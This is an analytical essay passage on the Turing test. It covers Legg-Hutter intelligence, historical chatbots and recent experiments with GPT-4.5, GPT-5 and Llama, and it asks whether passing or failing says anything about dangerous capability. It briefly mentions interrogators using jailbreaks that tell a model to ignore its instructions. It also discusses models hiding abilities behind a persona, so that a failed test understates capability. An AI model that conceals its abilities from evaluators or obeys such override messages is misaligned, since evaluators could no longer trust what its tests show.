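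Turney rejected French's argument but accepted his conclusion that the test is too strong, since a truly alien intellect would inevitably fail it. French (2000) also rejected proposals for stricter tests that would compare bodies as well as conversation, because he thought the typed version was already "too hard and too anthropocentric".

### Seagulls and aeroplanes

French illustrated the problem with a story about two philosophers trying to define flight on a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying up isn't enough either, because clouds and balloons do that, and neither are wings and feathers, because penguins have them but don't fly. The philosophers give up on a definition and adopt the Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, run any experiment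 they like, and certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which.

The Seagull Test correctly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rules out helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers see nothing wrong with this, because they want to be certain about whatever they certify, and they assure inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing". That policy is reasonable for awarding certificates but would be terrible for air defence, because islanders who used the test to decide what could attack them from the air would dismiss every bomber.

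Hayes and Ford drew the comparison from the history of engineering. Inventors imitated birds for centuries, and around 1900 the United States granted a patent for a flying suit covered in feathers. While nobody knew how birds stayed up, copying them was a reasonable way to find out which features mattered. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on particular problems. The Wright brothers dealt separately with lift, stability, steering and the ratio of power to weight, using box kites and catapults, which have no counterpart in birds. Engineers could recognise an aerofoil (the wing shape that produces lift) in a gull's wing only after they had worked out the theory behind it.

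An aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, so no aircraft will ever pass a Turing test for flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, remarking that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that fly enough like pigeons to fool other pigeons.

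Hayes and Ford expected AI to develop in the same way. A machine assembled from the field's most successful techniques would be extraordinarily fast and accomplished at some things and strangely inept at others. They welcomed these specialised programs, which they called "idiot savants", and thought that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. They also suspected that people who feared superhuman machines were imagining machines with superhuman political ambition. But a specialised program can be dangerous without any ambition of its own, because the person using it can supply the ambition.

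A defender of the human standard can point out that flight is easier to verify than thought. Engineers didn't need to compare an aeroplane with a seagull because anyone can see whether it stays up, but nobody can observe another mind directly. Harnad says he believes other people have minds because they are indistinguishable from him in all the relevant respects. If resemblance is the only evidence of a mind, people are the obvious standard of comparison.

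This is a good defence of the test as evidence about minds, but it doesn't support treating failure as evidence of safety. People can observe harm, like flight, without comparing its cause to a human being. Investigators can establish that a program shut down a hospital's computers whether or not the program converses like a person.

A defender might therefore make a weaker claim, that anything competent enough to do severe harm *could* pass if somebody set it up to imitate a person. This is plausible for a system with very broad abilities, which would probably know enough about people to imitate one and could hide its unusual talents. It is much less plausible for the machines with uneven abilities that Hayes and Ford described, because a machine cannot hide what it does badly. Even if the weaker claim were true, a system's failure would be reassuring only if its developers had tried hard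 to make it pass.

### A definition of intelligence that leaves people out

French suggested that researchers might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence without reference to human beings. They collected experts' informal definitions and distilled them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

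In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices this after several rounds and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job can take this form. The agent doesn't need to understand language, because it can learn what to aim for from the rewards, much as animals learn from treats.

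Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
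- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousand times less.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's final score.

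There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test question that gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expected next number is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter wanted the weights to reward agents that expect the simpler pattern, at least on average.

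Under this definition, an agent can fail the Turing test and still be very highly intelligent. Playing the imitation game against a human interrogator is one environment among infinitely many, and a complicated one. An agent that collected no reward there would lose at most that environment's weight from its score. Even if a 1,000-bit program could describe the game, which is far shorter than is realistic, the loss would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score especially well, because the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

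One serious problem with the definition is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's score exactly. Legg and Hutter accepted this and compared their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Statisticians can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern but never for all of them, so a sequence that passes every check they run might still not be random. Legg and Hutter argued that their definition is still useful because it gives researchers an ideal for practical tests to approximate.

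The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but because the weights are powers of two, a change of 20 bits can make an environment count about a million times more or less.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how badly this can distort the scores. They took an arbitrary policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and constructed a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment with a trap. The environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. On this reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

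The same method can also give a low score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original definition. Leike and Hutter put most of the weight, say 99%, on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best agent scores at least 0.99. They considered such reference machines unnatural, but found no satisfactory way to define a natural one, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

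A third difficulty would remain even with a sensible reference machine. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below that level. A power company's computer network, with all its machines, software and staff, would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so the ability to break into it would add almost nothing to the score.

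Legg and Hutter accepted that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on their measure of intelligence, since it could do only one thing. A program that could only break into power companies' networks would score very low for the same reason, but this would be no more reassuring than a failed Turing test. To find out what the program could do, testers would have to give it a network to attack.

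## Contests and public games, 1966 to 2023

From the 1960s onwards, people ran versions of the Turing test as demonstrations, competitions and eventually an online game. Some very simple programs did well, although they could do almost nothing except produce replies. They seem to be counterexamples to the claim that passing is sufficient for dangerous capability, but that depends on what the program and judges had to do at each event.

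### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. He named it ELIZA, after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a lady.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) set out to explain his program of that name plainly enough that it would no longer seem magical. ELIZA searches each sentence for keywords. Every keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and rules that build a reply from those parts. For example, one template for the keyword "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so it splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule drops the first part, puts the third between "I" and "you",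 and adds a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work equally well with a nonsense word in place of "hate", because it doesn't depend on what the words mean.

If a sentence has several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranks "I", so "I know everybody laughed at me" can produce "Who in particular are you thinking of". If a sentence has no keyword, the program types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

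The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as do the knowledge and insight that the patient attributes to the other speaker.

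Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, and others confided in it even though they knew it was a program. In a story by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, reproduced on Seton Hill University's website, Weizenbaum told his secretary that he could read the logs of all the conversations, and she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy. The tendency to credit simple programs with understanding or feeling is now called the ELIZA effect.

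ELIZA understood nothing its users typed. It discarded nearly all of it, so it couldn't detect the contradiction when a user who had claimed to be unmarried later mentioned his wife. Weizenbaum saw a danger in the illusion of understanding, because people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output and might trust the judgement of a program that had none. A program needs very little ability to cause this danger, since it comes from people's misplaced trust.

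### PARRY

Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. It classified whatever the interviewer typed as hostile, friendly or neutral, then adjusted three numbers labelled fear, anger and mistrust. Insults raised anger, and physical threats raised fear. The program then chose a reply from prepared lists based on those numbers and the topic. With high anger and moderate fear and mistrust, it might reply "Do you know what you are doing?"

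In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues asked eight psychiatrists to interview patients by teletype and rate how paranoid they were, without telling them that one of the "patients" might be a program. Another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. Of the 41 psychiatrists, 20 gave the real patient the higher final rating, 15 gave it to the program, PARRY, and six rated them equal. PARRY seemed about as paranoid as the patients, but the psychiatrists were not trying to detect a machine.

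The trial that made PARRY famous asked judges to identify the machine. Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists (*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, 1972). They added a control by sending 200 psychiatrists transcripts of a version that chose PARRY's sentences at random (*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, 1973).

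| Judges | Program | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | Random version | 69 | 34 (49%) |

All three groups did no better than guessing, so a program that ignored the conversation was as hard to pick out as PARRY. The psychiatrists rated the random version more bizarre than the patients, at an average of 4.89 against 2.38, but presumably many of them attributed this to illness. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking judges to pick out the machine was too coarse a test, and that ratings of particular traits were more informative.

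The samples were also small. With 41 replies, the 95% confidence interval for psychiatrists' accuracy in judging PARRY runs from about 36% to 67%, so the trial couldn't rule out a real ability to spot the machine. The design also made the judges' task harder, because they couldn't ask questions and the psychiatrists who did ask them didn't know that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

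*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) recounts the parody with which Weizenbaum responded. He announced a model of an autistic patient, which he said responded exactly as such a patient does, "that is, not at all". The model needed only a typewriter, with no computer attached.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, turned the test into an annual contest. He promised $100,000 to the first program to pass the full test, and a smaller prize each year to the most human-like entry. Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, and Weizenbaum was a member.

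The committee knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so it made the first contest easier. Each witness, human or machine, had a single topic. The judges had to keep to that topic and talk as they would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computer science through a newspaper advertisement. Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

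Faulty equipment removed two of the four hidden people on the day, and the delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Both remaining people had higher average rankings than all six programs, but judges called a program human in eight of their 60 verdicts on programs. Five of those eight went to the winning program, written by Joseph Weintraub. Three judges took one of the people, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. At least one thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

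Shieber, a referee at the contest, credits Weintraub's win to his choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", which is really a style. The program echoed the judges' sentences much as ELIZA did, and made the same sort of mistakes. When a judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", its answer ended "difficult for you aren't i?" This would have been an obvious fault in a program that was supposed to discuss burgundy, but it could pass for a joke in a whimsical one. Shieber calls the trick "PARRY's finesse", after the earlier program whose failures to respond looked like symptoms of paranoia.

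The rule against trickery also protected the programs. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own entry as a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

Shieber concluded that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks", including random typing errors, and had no clear scientific purpose. He compared it to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, awarded every year to whoever got highest off the ground. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, competitors build bigger springs instead of working on wings. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women".

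Loebner replied to Shieber that AI needed the contest to measure the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). The first contest gives this defence little support. Its organiser, Robert Epstein, concluded from the results that AI had made little progress in 25 years. Shieber thought the field had made important progress in that time, but that an annual contest couldn't detect it. Dennett made the more modest claim that the event might teach people something about social psychology.

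The contest dropped its restriction on topics in 1995, but entrants still relied on a strong character. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, as having strong views on Bill Clinton. The 1998 winner played a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for help. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) notes that nobody had won the main prize by then. The last contest took place in 2019.

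### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges at a competition at the Royal Society in London that it was human, and the event was widely publicized as a pass. Three programmers had developed the character, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, in 2001. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that critics said the persona was meant to make the judges more forgiving. Judges could attribute grammatical mistakes and gaps in knowledge to the boy's age and his writing in a foreign language, when these faults should have shown that he was a machine.

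The claim also depended on a pass mark of 30%, which some people derive from Turing's forecast. A score of 33% beats that mark, but two-thirds of the judges weren't fooled. Weintraub's program would have passed by the same mark in 1991, when half the judges took it for a person.

### "Human or Not?"

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs ran a two-party test as an online game. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Messages could have at most 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. Jannai and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million players and over 10 million guesses in the first month.

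The bots ran on several large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The developers gave each bot a persona and often some local news, and slowed its replies to the speed of human typing. One bot was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro, whose instructions made her witty, careless about spelling and bad at maths. She also refused to answer factual questions.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% of the time when it was a bot. Jannai and colleagues describe 60% as not much higher than chance and consider Turing's forecast partly borne out. Players judged the bots human in 40% of games, which would pass by the 30% mark. The bots clearly failed when compared with real people, whom players judged human in 73% of games.

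The large sample makes these percentages precise, but it doesn't make the test more demanding. The players were self-selected, could play as often as they liked and had time for only a few questions per game. Some pretended to be bots, which probably lowered the human score.

Many players relied on manners and spelling. They identified foul-mouthed bots only 52.1% of the time, and they often mistook a bot's nonsensical message for a person pretending to be a bot. Players who asked for something that language models usually refuse, such as help with a crime, did better. They identified bots 64.9% of the time, probably because developers train the models to refuse. The advantage is small, but it means a safety measure can make a system easier to identify as a bot. Removing the measure might make the system both more human-like and more willing to help a criminal.

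These bots are poor counterexamples to sufficiency, since GPT-4 could do much more than Maria let on.

### What defenders of a strict test reply

The older programs are much better counterexamples. Weintraub's program and PARRY couldn't have planned a cyberattack or explained how to make a poison, and the random version of PARRY couldn't even respond to a question. If fooling about half the judges counts as passing, these programs passed, so passing isn't sufficient for dangerous capability.

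Defenders of a strict test deny that any of these programs passed. Before the first Loebner contest, Dennett warned, in a passage Shieber quotes, that tacit restrictions on the judges' questions often lead to "drastic overestimation" of computer systems. An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's paper listed four conditions for a meaningful test: unlimited topics, unlimited time, real interaction, and an interrogator who knows that one of the witnesses is a machine. PARRY's judges couldn't ask questions, the first Loebner contest restricted the topics, and "Human or Not?" allowed only two minutes.

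The later Loebner contests support this reply. From 2004 to 2007, judges had more than twenty minutes with each witness and could raise any subject, and no program won the prize for passing by text alone. Chatbots that relied on a persona and a few tricks did worst when judges had the most freedom.

The reply is right about the strict test, but it doesn't justify inferring danger from an announced pass. The announced passes came from short tests with untrained judges and a convenient pass mark, and a program that chose its sentences at random could do well under such weak conditions.

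## Controlled experiments with large language models

The contests couldn't show whether a program did well because it resembled a person or because its judges had no fair chance to tell it was a machine. An experiment can separate these explanations by giving the same judges several programs, including one they ought to recognize as a machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego did this with GPT-4.5 and other language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in May 2026.

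They had begun with two-party tests. In a public online game, GPT-4 with their best prompt persuaded interrogators that it was human 49.7% of the time. They and two colleagues reported a randomised experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). According to the summary in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), interrogators in that experiment judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, real people in 67% and ELIZA in 22%.

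The title of the 2024 paper claims more than those figures support, since GPT-4 scored 13 points lower than the real people. Interrogators who met equal numbers of people and machines would have been right 56.5% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. The researchers switched to the three-party test for the main experiment.

### Three parties and five minutes

Each interrogator saw a split screen with two conversations, one with a person and one with a machine. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machine's replies were delayed based on their length so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which one was the machine. After at most five minutes, interrogators chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and weren't told whether their verdicts were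 right.

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two groups played 1,023 usable games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the rules given to human players, a description of the interface and some news from after the model's training. The second set added a prompt to adopt the persona of a young, fairly introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models in a preliminary study. They then tested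 it in new games, so a lucky run in the preliminary study can't explain its success.

ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played without the persona. ELIZA tested whether the interrogators were guessing at random, in which case every machine would have won about half its games.

| Machine witness | Wins, undergraduates | Wins, Prolific | Wins, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
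| Llama with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| Llama without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

Interrogators correctly identified ELIZA as the machine in more than three-quarters of its games, so they were paying at least some attention. Yet they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human, over the real person, almost three times in four. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate was about 67% to 78%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

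Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, treat it as a sign of a faulty experiment if a machine is judged human more often than real people are, since by the logic of the test a machine should at best do as well as a person. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. People also differ in how well they fit it, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games through personality or writing style.

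This reply seems right, but it makes "indistinguishable" an awkward description of GPT-4.5. The model passed in the sense that interrogators mistook it for the human 73% of the time, so anyone who reversed their verdicts on this machine and these participants would have been right 73% of the time. Its conversation still differed from the human participants' in ways that a better-informed judge could use.

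### What the interrogators asked about

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, which Turing had expected to matter when he wrote his sample questions about sums and chess. In the rest, interrogators reached a verdict without asking questions that tested what the witness knew or could work out.

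The interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as one telling it to ignore them all. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these methods worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to favour them. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. People have written at great length about experiences such as being in love and feeling the wind on one's face, and the models trained on that writing.

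The interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of language (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). But verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One interrogator picked the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Ignorance is therefore a good cue that a witness is human, so a knowledgeable machine has to feign it to win.

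Even ELIZA benefited from what people expect of modern AI. Some of the interrogators who judged it to be human said an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. ELIZA won slightly more often than GPT-4o, presumably because thirty-odd years of jokes about its evasiveness had faded and people had come to expect polite, well-informed answers from a machine.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is short, and in the first experiment verdicts tended to be more accurate in longer games against Llama. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona.

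GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed again, meaning interrogators did no better than chance at finding the human.

GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific participants. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that either the extra time or the change of model could be responsible. Llama allows a cleaner comparison because it played with the same persona and against people from the same website in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. A drop of that size could easily be chance in samples this small, but it is also what we would expect if extra time helps interrogators a little. Using these results to estimate win rates in an hour-long test would be guesswork.

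### One model with two results

GPT-4.5 appears twice in the table of results, at the top with 73% and near the bottom with 35.5%. Its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model can do, were the same in both cases. The change from a clear failure to a clear pass came from a paragraph of instructions.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. This result should be read with caution because each group played only 60 to 80 games with each program. When the groups are combined, GPT-4.5 leads by 35.5% to 23.3%, and a simple test on the combined counts suggests that the lead is probably real (p ≈ 0.03). But even a real lead of 12 points would greatly understate the difference between the two programs, since ELIZA rearranges its user's sentences, while GPT-4.5 can write working code and answer questions on almost any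 academic subject.

Failing a Turing test doesn't show that a model lacks ability. An examiner who saw only the games without the persona would have ranked GPT-4.5 just above a program from the 1960s. Telling the model to use slang didn't add to its knowledge of chemistry, for example, and if anything the persona encouraged it to hide that knowledge.

The result doesn't by itself refute the claim that passing is necessary for danger, because casual conversation can't establish whether GPT-4.5 had a dangerous capability. A defender of the claim could also define a "system" as a model together with its prompt, so that GPT-4.5 with the persona and GPT-4.5 without it are two systems, one of which passes. This definition makes the claim consistent with the result, but a failed test would still give little reassurance. Anyone with access to the model can change the prompt in seconds, and failure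 under one prompt is very weak evidence of what the model will do under another.

The basic prompt also told GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator that it was human, so it can't have failed because it lacked that instruction. Like any other ability, imitating a person had to be elicited, and finding a prompt that worked well took testing several.

### Who gets the credit for a prompted pass

Critics object that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit for a pass like this. Temtsin and colleagues compare the prompt in the 2024 two-party experiment with Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. The prompt told GPT-4 that it was young and "kind of sassy", didn't know much and was bad at maths, which may have made interrogators more tolerant of its faults. In UC San Diego's account of the later study, Bergen himself said that the models can appear human but may be less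 able to work out how to do so.

Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions from somebody, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from Weizenbaum's script. A language model with no instructions would fail trivially by saying that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model, and nobody would then think the missing prompt mattered. Jones and Bergen also reject the charge that the persona is just a trick. They argue that a machine can't win by tricks alone, even though superficial faults can make it lose, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of its games.

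The first part of this answer is a convincing defence of the claim that the system passed, but the last part is weaker. Style was the reason interrogators gave most often, and if they decide by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who happens to write stiffly. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving the persona to half of the human witnesses would have tested this, but the experiment didn't do so.

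A later Finnish experiment left most of the prompt writing to the model. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that their human players received and asked it to write a prompt for the machine's part. They used that prompt unchanged, except for an added instruction to match the approximate length of the human's answer. They had preregistered a prediction that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models train on, everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish, and Finns often use AI.

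The prediction was wrong. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and three were too unsure to count as either. Many judges had taken colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author. In the 58 rounds in which judges relied on language, wrong verdicts clearly outnumbered right ones. Judges did better when they relied on what they knew about the typical behavior and limits of language models.

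This is good evidence against the view that a model can pass only with a researcher's help, and it suggests that Bergen's remark may already be out of date for newer models. But the experiment was small. Among the 33 judges who reached a decision, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%, so it doesn't rule out a real ability to identify the human. Matching the length of the answers also removed a cue the judges could have used.

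### Experiments that the machine lost

Other researchers ran three-party tests at about the same time and got the opposite result. The smallest test, reported in Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), consisted of ten games of about seven minutes each over WhatsApp. The interrogators identified the machine in nine. According to Temtsin and colleagues, Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing. That figure is actually the probability of getting exactly nine games out of ten right by guessing at random. It does show that the interrogators probably weren't guessing, but with only ten games, their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

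Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put the interrogator alone in a room with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Interrogators practised with the equipment first, had no time limit, and gave their verdict by sticking "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" labels on the laptops. Nobody played more than once. The researchers excluded students and staff from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogators shouldn't be experts about machines.

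Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

The researchers also ran the party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, so the machine's result can be compared with the men's, as Turing originally proposed, as well as with chance. The men fooled the interrogators in 21 of 37 cases and the machine fooled them only once, so it clearly failed by Turing's rule.

Rahimov and colleagues, at Ariel University in Israel, compared two versions of the test using Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the Llama that passed in San Diego. In the simple version, a participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always a machine. The enhanced version lasted five minutes and had two witnesses. It also used a quiz to exclude people who hadn't read the instructions, and paid the interrogator and the human witness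 a bonus of 50 cents each if the verdict was right.

| | Right verdicts, simple test | Right verdicts, enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| With a persona prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The two tests are hard to compare directly. Every partner in the simple test was a machine, so a participant who called everybody a machine would have scored 100% without any skill. The enhanced test also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell whether the second witness, the extra minutes, the quiz or the money made the difference.

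The results are still relevant to sufficiency, because more than half of the participants in the simple test took a model with only a billion parameters and a persona for a person. In the enhanced test, the model won 9 of 31 games (29%), one win short of the 30% mark. A model this small also has far fewer abilities that a conversation could fail to reveal than the GPT-4 bots in "Human or Not?", though Rahimov and colleagues tested only its conversation.

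### Why the experiments disagree

The three-party experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter. For the studies that tried more than one machine, this table shows the best-performing one:

| Experiment | Machine | Time limit | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | GPT-4.5, young persona | 5 minutes | 69 of 254 (27%) |
| Jones and Bergen, third study | GPT-5, same persona | 15 minutes | 61 of 150 (41%) |
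| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, its own prompt | None | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced test | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 5 minutes | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | About 7 minutes | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | None | 36 of 37 (97%) |

Differences between the models explain part of the pattern, since the three that lost were older or much smaller than the three that won. Temtsin and colleagues chose GPT-4-Turbo partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4, and they suggest that their result may extend to other language models, but the Finnish result with ChatGPT 5.2 counts against that. The model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o without a persona won 22% of its games in San Diego and even ELIZA won 23%, while GPT-4-Turbo won 3% in New Zealand.

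The prompt is a likely cause. The New Zealand prompt told the model to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Formal language full of errors is odd, and interrogators in other experiments often treated formal language as a sign of a machine. The prompt also told the model to play a student at Canterbury, where the participants came from, so an interrogator could ask about the campus. The experiment in effect tested GPT-4-Turbo with one particular prompt, and the San Diego results show how much a different prompt might have changed the outcome.

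Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines may have passed earlier tests because the games were short. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine. Their data give this explanation little support, since the length of a game didn't predict whether the verdict was right. However, interrogators made only one mistake against the machine, so the analysis was almost certain to find no effect. The 15-minute study in San Diego is better evidence, and both models passed it.

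A longer game does not always involve more questioning. The Finnish games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but everyone had to answer another player's questions while asking their own, and the median judge asked only five questions. The 15-minute games in San Diego probably involved more questioning.

The results may also depend on who the judges are. Llama with a persona won 65% of its games against Prolific workers and 45% against undergraduates, a gap too large to be due to chance. The prompts differed slightly between the groups, but Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from what they had in common with the human witnesses, such as current slang and places to eat on campus. The undergraduates also asked more questions about logic and maths. Rahimov and colleagues suspect that playing eight rounds in alternating roles confused people, and they object that the San Diego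 participants were not offered a bonus. They also think ELIZA's wins show that the set-up was flawed.

Segersven and Henttonen draw on two decades of sociological research with similar games, in which outsiders try to pass as members of a group. In that research, judges catch an impostor when their ability to pick out members exceeds the impostor's fluency. In an earlier experiment that Segersven and Henttonen cite, rock climbers questioned a language model posing as one of them. Its slang and facts were right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. Whether a model passes therefore depends on the prompt and the judges as well as the model.

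### The trouble with proving no difference

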